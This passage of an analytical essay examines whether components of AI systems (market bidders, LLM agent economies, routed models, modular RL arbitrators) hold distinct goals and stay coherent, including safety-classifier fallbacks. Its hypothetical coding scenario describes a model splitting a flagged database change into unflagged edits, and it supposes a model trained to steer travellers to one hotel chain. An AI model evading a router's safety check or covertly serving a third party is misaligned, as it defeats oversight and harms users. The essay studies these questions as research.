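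Market-based systems avoid this by making components pay for control. In John Holland's bucket brigade, from 1985, simple rules bid to act on the current state, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it. A rule that only prepares the way for a later success can therefore earn something from it. Suppose rule A pays 2 to act first and moves a block that was in the way. Rule B then pays A 5 to act next and completes the task for a reward of 8. Each makes a profit of 3, although only B received the reward directly. If A hadn't moved the block, B would have had no reason to bid.

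*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* points out that Holland's payments could create money from nothing, and that a rule could sometimes profit from an action that didn't help the system. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber later required the total amount of credit to stay constant, and Eric Baum added strict property rights.

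Baum named his system the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, and tested it on block-stacking puzzles. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* explains that an agent's price comes to estimate the future reward from using it, and that the market picks the agent with the highest estimate. A new agent can enter only if its expected profit is higher than that of its direct competitors. The aim, according to *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999), was to give each agent "the motivation of improving performance of the whole system". The question is when the pursuit of private profit has that effect.

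### A second-price auction

Chang and colleagues answered this question precisely for one kind of auction. Each component in their system has a fixed way of changing the state and a neural network that learns how much to bid. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose winning is worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to three components. If each bids that amount, the first wins, pays the second-highest bid of 0.6 and makes a profit of 0.2. Bidding more wouldn't change the price it pays, and if it bid less than 0.6, it would lose the auction and the profit. The second component could win by bidding 0.9, but it would pay 0.8 for something worth 0.6 to it. Whatever the others bid, each component does best by bidding exactly what winning is worth to it, so control goes to the component for which winning is worth the most.

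The value of winning comes from the next auction. The winner's profit is

U = r + γ b_next − b_second

where r is any immediate reward, b_next is the highest bid for the state it leaves behind, b_second is the second-highest bid in the current auction and γ is a discount on future rewards. With γ = 1, the first component's 0.8 might consist of an immediate reward of 0.1 and a bid of 0.7 from whichever component acts next. If every component bids the reward that the system can expect after that component acts and the others then act as well as possible, the auctions produce the best policy for the system. Chang and colleagues prove that no component can gain by departing from these bids alone.

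That result depends on several conditions:

- The reward has to include everything that matters to the system. If it leaves out some harm, the bids will leave it out too.
- Later bids have to reflect the value of the state. A component that leaves a useless state behind can still profit if the next bidder overpays.
- The payment that one component makes has to match the payment that the previous one receives. In the formula above, the previous winner receives the highest bid but the next winner pays only the second-highest, and the difference can inflate prices.
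- Each component needs a close competitor. Chang and colleagues provide one by creating at least two copies of every component, which also makes the two highest bids equal when everyone bids honestly.

They also show how bidding can go wrong. In their example, winning is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and makes a profit of 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so it has no reason to change its bid, and the system keeps using the worse component. Adding copies doesn't strictly rule this out, because three other bidders could all bid 0 as well, but it does make the situation harder to sustain during learning, since a few positive bids from competitors would soon make overbidding expensive.

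The experiments support the need for competition and matched payments. In one task, the components had to move along a line of states to reach a reward of 0.8 at the far end. The systems without copies failed to learn the best policy. Copies alone were not enough, because when payments didn't match, the component for moving left came to outbid the one for moving right. The system with both copies and matched payments learned most efficiently.

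Competition also matters if components can plan ahead, because one could profit by making the work hard for its rivals to continue. In the honest auction above, the first component earns 0.2 only because it is better than its nearest rival. Suppose it could choose its actions freely and left the work in a form that only it could easily continue. Winning the next auction might then be worth 0.7 to it and 0.1 to its rival, for a profit of 0.6, even though the system would have been better off with a state worth 0.8. If an identical copy bid against it, the price would rise to 0.7 and its profit would fall to zero. Chang and colleagues also avoid the problem by having components learn only how to bid and optimise only their profit from the current auction.

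These bidders do have distinct goals in a narrow sense. A bidder's profit lies outside its own output, the bidder must bid differently in different states to earn it, and when one bidder profits, another often can't. Kenton and colleagues' method of counting agents would probably count each bidder separately. But a bidder can affect the world only by taking or declining control, and when the conditions hold, bidders pursuing their own profit together behave like one agent that maximises the system's reward.

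### A market of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced Baum's simple agents with language-model agents that can choose among many actions. The agents all run on one frozen model and differ in their prompts. Each has one prompt for when it may bid and another for how to act. An agent that wins pays its fixed bid to the previous winner, and the last agent to act receives the task's reward. Agents also pay a regular rent. The system removes those that go bankrupt, makes altered copies of the richest and rewrites the prompts of some that failed.

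The agents can change even though their weights are frozen, because profit determines which prompts the system keeps and copies. Ordinary expert training lacks this kind of inheritance. If a prompt leads an agent to leave work in a state that others will pay for, the system is likely to copy that prompt, whether or not anyone intended the behaviour.

The agents improved, but their average results are less impressive than the headline figures. On mathematics problems, agents that could each write only short passages started at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent. Their average over runs was 43.9%, below the single agent's score. On financial research, they averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for the single agent. Removing the auction lowered that average to 48.0%, while removing the process that learns from failed agents lowered it to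 26.0%. Rewriting the prompts of failed agents thus seems to contribute more than the bidding.

Qi and colleagues prove that, in situations that keep recurring, the highest surviving bid should approach the value of the best available agent. An agent that bids too high loses money on average and eventually goes bankrupt. If bids are too low, a good newcomer can bid slightly more and still profit. The proof assumes that good newcomers keep appearing and that payoffs don't change over time. Payoffs in a real population may well change, since each agent's income depends on which others survive.

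Groups of agents are harder to discipline through bankruptcy, because payments within a group cancel out and only its dealings with outsiders change its total funds. If two agents together earn 3 from tasks and pay out 2 in rent and other costs, they have 1 left over, however much they charge each other. As long as enough of the money reaches both, they can survive even if other agents would serve the system better. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a cartel could persist or become a monopoly. They tested a different route to monopoly by adding one agent with access to every tool, but that agent did not displace the specialists.

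It is unclear whether any one of these agents has profit as its goal. An agent may simply follow its prompt, for example by checking company filings, and survive because that is profitable. One could test this by letting the agents read the payment rules and their own balances, then adding a bonus for handing work to a particular successor that doesn't help with the task. If an agent began making those handovers as soon as it read about the bonus, it would be trying to increase its own income. If the handovers became common only after several rounds of bankruptcy and copying, they would be the result of selection rather than of any one agent's pursuit of profit.

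## Routing among whole models

Router-R1 and MAESTRO choose among models that each have their own weights, unlike the agents in *Economy of Minds*. Different teams may have trained these models for different purposes. A complete model can act without the other components, and its training has usually ended before the router first selects it.

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it with example answers and rewards to shape its behavior. Post-training might teach one model to finish programming jobs and another to refuse dangerous requests. In use, each model also has its own instructions and context (the text currently available to it). It may have tools, such as a web browser, and a memory that lasts between conversations.

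The table compares a complete model with an ordinary expert on the four conditions for a component goal.

| Condition | Token-level expert | Complete model |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over actions | One of several contributions to a single token | Every word and tool call while it is in charge |
| Information about circumstances | The hidden state of the current token | Instructions, conversation, tool results and sometimes memory |
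| A process that could tie behaviour to an outcome | The loss of the whole model | Its own pre-training and post-training |
| An outcome that other components don't promote | Little reason to expect one | Depends on who trained it and for what |

The first three conditions can hold before anyone trains a router. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* introduced "dots", agents that run on the model GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working on a goal between conversations. The fourth condition is still open for dots, because the user sets the goal and every dot runs on the same model.

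A complete model is also easier to test. An experimenter can run it alone, record which outcomes it favours, then return it to the system and see whether it still favours them, which is not possible with a token-level expert.

### OpenAI's router and what replaced it

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models joined by a router, though many users took it for a single model (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them in real time. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over.

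OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were correct. These signals can conflict, since people sometimes prefer a flattering wrong answer. But OpenAI used them to train the router, so they directly affected how often each model ran, not which outcomes either model promoted.

The router changed which models people used. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The fast and reasoning models differed mainly in speed and skill. A difference in purpose is easier to see in another of the router's jobs, sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them.

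The system card also announced a plan to merge these abilities into one model, and OpenAI has since done most of this. In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free and Go users, and in March 2026 it made it an optional setting for paying users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that a single model would give Plus and Pro users both quick answers and longer reasoning. It also said that asking for more effort should no longer feel like switching to a model with a different tone or style.

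By late October 2026, paying ChatGPT users set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol for every level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra for the top level, Pro. ChatGPT still switches models automatically when an allowance runs out. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6.

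### Falling back to another model

Other automatic switches exist for safety. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to detect particular kinds of content, on every request to its strongest models. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists which models fell back to which as of autumn 2026. Risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for some work on building large language models and for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, which may reroute suspicious requests to GPT-5.2.

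This is a simple form of learned routing, because the classifier is learned but engineers fix the destination in advance. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. This can give that model much more control than it would have if a router chose again for every query.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if a classifier stops an answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the words already written. They tell developers to leave the first model's private reasoning out of the next call, because including it would break the call. The first model's plan would therefore carry over only if the model had stated it in its answer. When several agents work in one session, only the blocked agent changes model, so Fable 5 and its fallback can work on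 the same job at the same time.

None of this suggests competing aims. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology request, the request goes from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so would be less useful to someone planning harm. Only the classifier clearly has a separate objective, though it resembles the thermostat-like filter discussed earlier. Its objective can still clash with the user's. The first version blocked almost all biology questions, and in Anthropic's tests a retrained version cut fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%.

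### Do models differ in what they prefer?

The fourth condition depends on whether models favour different outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it preferred. They put each question in both orders, since models can favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it:

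P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The team also wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models tended to rate a starting situation by where it was likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the team made the probabilities unrealistic. Rating situations by their likely outcomes is closer to having a goal than a fixed liking for certain words would be, though the models were only answering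 questions.

The same study gives a good reason to doubt that routed models would have distinct goals. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across model families, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause. But models with similar utilities can still conflict. If two models' utilities were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the models would disagree about which outcome was better in about one pair out of seven.

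Critics doubt that answers to such questions predict what a model will do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts the study among those that measure stated preferences, and points out that these often diverge from behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. The models' answers were therefore consistent, but the paper's title reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

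*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids part of this problem by making models carry out the tasks they choose. It tested 20 models from ten providers and found that all of them had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. They favoured explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and avoided questions involving uncomfortable truths. So the similarity extends to choices with consequences and to models from different companies.

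*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose investments consistently, but that models from different developers built materially different portfolios from the same menu. Fine-tuning could also set an open model's risk tolerance precisely to a chosen level. A single developer could therefore give two copies of one model different preferences, at least when choosing investments.

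A possible explanation is that models mostly agree on which outcomes are better but differ in how much of one they would give up for another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found this pattern within individual models across deployment contexts. Each model's ranking of 50 outcomes from different domains stayed mostly stable when the context changed, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by large factors.

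The curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to quantities shows how this can happen. For N units of a good X, it is

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

If two goods both have a = 0.5, raising b by 0.5 for one of them multiplies the exchange rate between them by about 2.7, because utility depends on the logarithm of quantity. Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. An exchange rate like that could change a great deal in another context, even if the model's broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed.

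The contexts mattered most for decisions about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups. Two models in one system would also be most likely to clash over these decisions, so an apparent difference between the models could come from their instructions.

### Models from several developers

Some research systems already mix models from competing companies. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a router with 7 billion parameters to split a task into subtasks and assign each one to a frozen commercial model. The router chose among nine models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and could take up to eight turns. The system averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks, about 16% more than the best agent workflow they compared it with.

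During reinforcement learning, the team gave the router only anonymous labels for the models and reshuffled them every episode, so it could not learn to favour a brand and had to choose models by their results. The reward depended mainly on a check of the final answer, with a smaller adjustment for cost. If one coding model asks before deleting files and another does not, but their programs pass the same tests at the same cost, the reward would favour neither model. Both ways of handling risk could therefore remain in the system.

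Cui and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, which cannot show whether the nine models favoured different outcomes. No one seems to have published an experiment that gives models known, conflicting preferences and then routes one task between them. An experimenter could set those preferences beforehand by fine-tuning the models, and would then know what to look for.

### A coding task shared by two models

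Suppose a company asks its coding agent to update a billing program by 6 p.m. The system contains a "finisher", trained to complete tasks, and a "guard", trained to refuse risky steps. The router gives ordinary work to the finisher and calls the guard when a step looks dangerous. Near the end, the update requires a change to the live customer database. There are three options:

| Action | Chance of meeting the deadline | Chance of losing customer records |
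|---|---|---|
| Change the database now | 95% | 10% |
| Make a backup first | 80% | 1% |
| Stop and ask an engineer | 40% | 0% |

If a model values meeting the deadline at 1 and losing the records at −w, then changing the database now is worth 0.95 − 0.10w, making a backup is worth 0.80 − 0.01w, and asking is worth 0.40. Changing the database now is best if w is below about 1.7, making a backup is best if w is between about 1.7 and 40, and asking is best if w is above 40.

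A finisher with w = 1 would change the database at once, while a guard with w = 50 would stop and ask. Models with w = 3 and w = 30 would both make a backup, although the second gives the records ten times as much weight. A large difference in preferences can therefore have no effect on a particular task, while a small one can matter if the two weights fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The models could also disagree about the facts. Suppose the finisher has a weight of 3 but estimates only a 2% chance of losing records if it changes the database now. Making the change is then worth 0.89 to it and making a backup 0.77, so it would make the change. If a trial run showed that the risk was really 10%, making the change would be worth only 0.65, and the finisher would make the backup. Its disagreement with a more cautious guard would have been about the size of the risk, not about which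 outcome to promote.

Passing the task back and forth provides further evidence. Suppose the guard stops to ask an engineer, nobody replies, and the router returns the task to the finisher. If the finisher tries the same command again, it may only have a habit of running the next step. If it splits the change into small edits that the router doesn't flag, a goal of finishing would explain its behaviour better than a habit would. To test the guard, we could disable its power to refuse, as with the safety model described earlier, and see whether it makes the backup itself. We could also tell it that the database is a disposable copy. If it still refused, it would be reacting to the type of command.

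The two models might even have identical weights and differ only in their instructions, one told to finish the work and the other to review it for danger. An experimenter could check for this by running each model under each instruction and counting how often it changes the database at once. The results might look like these invented figures:

| | Told to finish | Told to review |
|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 90% | 20% |
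| Guard | 85% | 15% |

Here changing the instruction makes a difference of 70 percentage points and changing the model makes a difference of 5, so "finisher" and "guard" are mostly roles set by the instruction. If the finisher changed the database immediately 90% of the time and the guard did so 15% of the time, whatever their instructions, the difference would come from the models.

### Is this the likeliest route to distinct goals?

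The main argument against this claim is that models in one system often have the same developer. OpenAI's router and Anthropic's fallbacks chose among each company's own models, which probably share much of their training data and many of their training targets. This objection seems right for current consumer products. The fine-tuning result shows that a developer could make its models differ, but a developer that wants a consistent product has little reason to. Mazeika and colleagues found convergence across model families, so a weaker form of the objection also applies to models from different companies.

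Another objection is that a router may call a model for only one turn. This limits what the model can do but doesn't remove a goal that training put in its weights. When the router calls it again, the model can read the record of the task and continue to promote the same outcome. In a coding agent, one turn can also include many commands. The objection is more convincing when a model only answers a question and another component decides what to do with the answer, because the model may then have too little control to count as a subagent.

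The best argument for the claim is that organisations can train models for conflicting ends. The travel-booking agent described earlier might send questions about rooms to a model that a hotel chain trained to fill its own hotels. The traveller wants a cheap room near the station, but the model earns its reward when someone books with the chain. If the model steered travellers to the chain's hotels across many different requests, it would have a distinct goal, and this could happen even if training went as intended. By contrast, the two experts in the maze example needed an ambiguous reward and an accurate router to develop distinct goals, and the experts in BAR had to stay similar enough to merge.

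Whole-model routing therefore seems the most likely way for a system to end up with components that have distinct goals, though the router would mostly select among goals the models already had. ChatGPT's move from a router to one model with adjustable effort makes distinct goals less likely there, but an agent that calls other companies' models could acquire a component with a conflicting goal whenever one of those companies retrains its model.

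## What distinct goals would do to the coherence of the whole

If some components have distinct goals, like the hotel chain's model inside the travel agent's system, the system may still act as one agent. Whether it does depends more on how it decides between those goals than on how far they differ.

The standard test of coherence is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 1 unit for each improvement. If they start with juice, a trader can sell them coffee, then tea, then juice again. They end up with the drink they started with and 3 units less.

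An agent whose preferences contain no cycles avoids this trap. Its preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap either outcome for the other for free, and would choose whichever one came with a small bonus. An agent whose preferences are complete and transitive, and which treats gambles consistently, acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Completeness is the condition that groups have trouble meeting.

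### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth argued in a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*, that a system can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function. His example is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. It won't trade pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse.

A committee of two would behave this way if every trade needed unanimous consent. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. If u_i is the utility of member i, the committee swaps x for y only when

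u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for every member i

Plain pizza gives the two members utilities of (0, 0), pepperoni gives (1, 0), mushroom gives (0, 1) and both toppings give (1, 1). Swapping pepperoni for mushroom would lower the pepperoni lover's utility by 1, so that member vetoes it, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse. Nobody can pump money out of this committee through a loop of trades. Ending with the same pizza and less money would leave both members worse off, so at least one trade must have hurt a member, who would have vetoed it.

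Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of outcomes. He extends the idea to systems with a hidden internal state, such as financial markets. A market's choices depend on how wealth is spread among its traders, so it can be hard to exploit without having a utility function of its own.

### Would the members sign a contract?

Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the original essay was wrong, because such a committee misses gains that its own members would welcome. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

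| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes, using a random draw to keep the deal fair.

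Suppose that in 100 evenings John and David would get a chance to swap mushroom for anchovy on 10, and anchovy for pepperoni on 20 others. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one half. On average, ten evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on ten evenings, and John and David each gain an average of 0.1 per evening.

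Wentworth and Lorell claim that this trick works whenever the system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. If no such trio exists, a utility function can describe the system. The four pizzas in the original example contain no such trio, since pepperoni and mushroom can have equal utility. Adding money creates one, because the committee prefers mushroom with a coin to mushroom without it, but the pepperoni lover would still refuse to give up pepperoni for either.

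They list several weak points in their own argument. The members judge each trade by its immediate result but sign the contract for the sake of the future, which is odd unless a designer or a training process sets up the contract for them. The value of holding a particular pizza may also change as offers run out or new information arrives. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no random draw that both find attractive, although they might bet with each other instead.

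Critics replied that the lost gains come from judging trades one at a time, not from incomplete preferences. Suppose John and David hold mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. By comparing whole plans, they can see that accepting both offers is better for each of them than refusing both. They can follow that plan without forming a joint preference between mushroom and anchovy. Wentworth answered that such examples involve very few trades and that the outcome might differ in a world with many more opportunities. A critic responded that the formal result holds for decision problems of any size, and even for agents that are wrong about which choices they will face.

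The critics seem right about a single planner. Two separate members face a further difficulty. After the first trade they hold anchovy, David's favourite of the toppings on offer, and he would like to stop there. John should therefore agree to the plan only if something will make David keep to it. *Selection processes for subagents*, a 2022 essay, expresses a related doubt about human minds. It supposes that a brain contains a market of subagents, and questions whether making them smarter and better at communicating would lead them to cohere through contracts into something that robustly pursued the person's considered values.

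Another objection is that a system can have incomplete preferences without having parts with different goals. It may refuse to trade in either direction because it lacks information or cannot compute which option is better. Wentworth's result lets us describe such a system as a committee, but this doesn't show that the committee exists inside it. If a routed system kept whichever hotel it had already booked, that alone would not be evidence that its components had different goals.

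### A router gives nobody a veto

The unanimity result does not apply to routed systems, because a router usually puts one component in charge at a time. A trade goes through if that component favours it, regardless of the other components' preferences.

Suppose a router alternates between the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover from the earlier example. Each will pay 1 unit from a shared budget of 10 to get its own topping.

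| Step | Component in charge | Trade | Pizza afterwards | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Mushroom | 10 |
| 1 | Pepperoni lover | Pays 1 for pepperoni | Pepperoni | 9 |
| 2 | Mushroom lover | Pays 1 for mushroom | Mushroom | 8 |
| 3 | Pepperoni lover | Pays 1 for pepperoni | Pepperoni | 7 |
| 4 | Mushroom lover | Pays 1 for mushroom | Mushroom | 6 |

After ten steps the system has its original pizza and no money. Each component has consistent preferences, so the incoherence comes entirely from the way control passes between them. The committee with vetoes would have kept all 10 units.

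Adding a hidden state doesn't explain the loss away. Wentworth uses one to explain a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The traveller's preferences become consistent if we treat "New York, reached from Washington" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia" as different states. We could likewise count "mushroom, with the pepperoni lover about to act" as a separate state, but the system returns to exactly that state after every two trades, with 2 units less.

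Components that look ahead would avoid some of these losses. If only the final pizza matters, only the component with the last turn has a reason to pay for a switch, so the system loses at most 1 unit. But if each component values its own topping at 3 units for every step the system has it, each will keep switching, because the 3 units it gains exceed the 2 units spent on the switch and its reversal. Over ten steps, each component gets its topping five times, worth 15 units, and the shared budget loses 10, leaving each with a net value of 5. If they tossed a coin at the start and kept the winner's topping throughout, each could expect 14.5. Both would prefer the coin toss, but neither can make the other keep the winner's topping while the router keeps alternating between them.

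The parts of a real system might have many chances to undo one another's work. The adapters in the simulated house often regained control after another had acted, though their shared reward gave them little reason to reverse what it had done on purpose.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what a group's preferences must look like if the group is to be as coherent as its members. He assumed that each member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

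U(x) = Σ_i w_i u_i(x) + c

The weights w_i and the constant c are the same for every outcome x. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. It does not specify how to choose the weights, but once they are set, the group trades one member's interests against another's at a fixed rate.

A router's weights usually depend on the context. In the extreme case, one component has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, and these values change whenever control passes. The coding agent from the last section shows how this can go wrong. Its finisher treats losing the customer records as exactly as bad as missing the deadline, while its guard treats losing the records as 50 times as bad. Suppose the router sends a routine-looking step to the finisher and an alarming one to the guard, and each component must accept or reject a change of plan:

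| Change of plan | Decided by | Chance of meeting the deadline | Risk of losing the records | Value to the component in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip a check | Finisher | +15 points | +10 points | 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05 |
| Add a slow review | Guard | −30 points | −1 point | −0.30 + 0.50 = +0.20 |
| Both together | | −15 points | +9 points | |

Each component accepts its change, and the system ends up more likely both to miss the deadline and to lose the records. No fixed weighting of these two harms could produce both decisions. Losing the records would have to be less than 1.5 times as bad as missing the deadline for skipping the check to make sense, and more than 30 times as bad for the slow review to make sense.

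Passing control between components does not always violate Harsanyi's condition. A fixed weighted sum can recommend different actions in different contexts because the facts differ, and a router might select whichever component will do what the sum recommends. The rate of exchange may also change legitimately, for example if the routine-looking step affects only test data. A change in the rate is a problem when the reason for it does not affect the outcome, such as how alarming a command looks.

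An experimenter could measure coherence in a routed system by offering it many pairs of choices like these in different contexts and counting how often the combined result is worse by every component's standard. Giving the same pairs to each component alone would provide a baseline, since a single model may be inconsistent too.

### Adding up the modules' values

Harsanyi's theorem allows the parts of a coherent system to have different goals, provided that the weights stay fixed. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built this idea into a learning system. Each subagent has its own reward and learns a value Q_i(s, a), the future reward it expects if the system takes action a in state s. A central arbitrator then picks the action with the highest total:

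a* = argmax_a Σ_i Q_i(s, a)

The subagents send values rather than recommendations, so the arbitrator can find a compromise that is no subagent's first choice. But each subagent has to predict what the system will do next, and the result depends on how the subagent makes that prediction.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens if every module assumes it will control all later actions. Suppose two modules each have a goal worth 1 to them, and reaching either goal ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much.

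| Action | Value to module 1 | Value to module 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each module assigns waiting a value of 0.9, on the assumption that the system will reach that module's goal on the next step. The system can't reach both goals on that step, but the arbitrator adds the two values and selects waiting. The values are the same on the next step, so the system never moves.

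This resembles the old story of the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. But the problem isn't a tie. If goal 2 were worth only 0.5, waiting would still have a total of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and going to goal 1 would have a total of 1. Random tie-breaking wouldn't help either. The error comes from adding up what each module could get by having its own way, which is never less than what they can get from one shared action:

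Σ_i max_a Q_i(s, a) ≥ max_a Σ_i Q_i(s, a)

The problem can be fixed by having each module learn from the action the system actually takes next. This method is called Sarsa, whereas Q-learning assumes the next action will be the module's own best one. If the system waits twice in a row, Q-learning keeps the value of waiting at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for each module. Sarsa lowers it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the next action was to wait. If each update fully replaces the old value, the modules' total for waiting falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then 1.46, and drops below 1 at the sixth update, so the system goes to a goal. If it chooses goal 1, module 2 learns that waiting will bring it nothing, the total for waiting settles at 0.9, and the system goes straight to a goal from then on.

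Russell and Zimdars found that subagents reach the best policy for the whole system when they use Sarsa, but not when they use local Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues proved a similar result for modules that can see the full state and know how the arbitrator chooses. A module with a partial view has to guess the system's next action, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The test was a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. The maze had 75 places where fruit might appear, and each had its own module. When every module learned as if it would have control and the discount factor was 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the modules give less weight to later rewards and produced nearly perfect play. Modules that predicted the arbitrator's choices played almost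 as well at 0.9, and they did much better when the rewards were noisy.

Complete models could make the same mistake without any summing. A finisher might postpone a backup because it plans to make one later, even though the router is about to call a different model that has no such plan.

### Choosing one module at a time

W-learning, which Mark Humphrys developed in the 1990s, is closer to a router because it lets a single module choose each action. Each module estimates how much it would lose if the current leader chose instead:

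W_i(s) = Q_i(s, a_i) − Q_i(s, a_k)

Here a_i is the module's favourite action and a_k is the leader's. The module with the most to lose takes control. Consider two modules with these values:

| Action | Module A | Module B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Straight on | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Right | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Module A would lose 10 if the system went right, and module B would lose 9 if it went left. A's loss would be larger, so the system goes left. If it had gone straight instead, A would have lost only 1 and B would have gained 8. An arbitrator that added the modules' values would have gone straight, but a system that always takes one module's highest-valued action can't.

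Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, report that a negotiated version of W-learning had done worse than adding values on problems like theirs. But adding values requires the modules to measure their rewards on the same scale. Simpkins and Isbell demonstrate this with a simulated rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid, where one module looks for food and another avoids a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, a system that added values settled at a lower score.

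No voting rule can fully escape this difficulty. Simpkins and Isbell cite a result by Sooraj Bhat, Isbell and Michael Mateas, who applied an impossibility theorem about elections to modules. With three or more actions, no rule can do all of the following:

- handle every possible set of modules
- follow the modules when they all agree
- ignore irrelevant alternatives
- ignore the scale of each module's values
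- stop any one module from always getting its way

Their solution is a "benevolent dictator", a separate arbitrator with its own reward. In Simpkins and Isbell's version, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator is a learned router. It received 1 when the rabbit found food, 0 when the wolf caught it and 0.5 for any other step. It learned to put the wolf module in charge when the wolf was near and the food module in charge otherwise. Arbi-Q scored about as well as adding the modules' values did when their reward scales matched, and multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten made no difference.

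Arbi-Q's modules have separate rewards, which may be unrelated to the router's. The system is still partly coherent because the router's reward governs every choice of module over time. But the router can choose only from the actions the modules offer, so it may still miss one that none of them offers, such as going straight on.

### Four needs in one body

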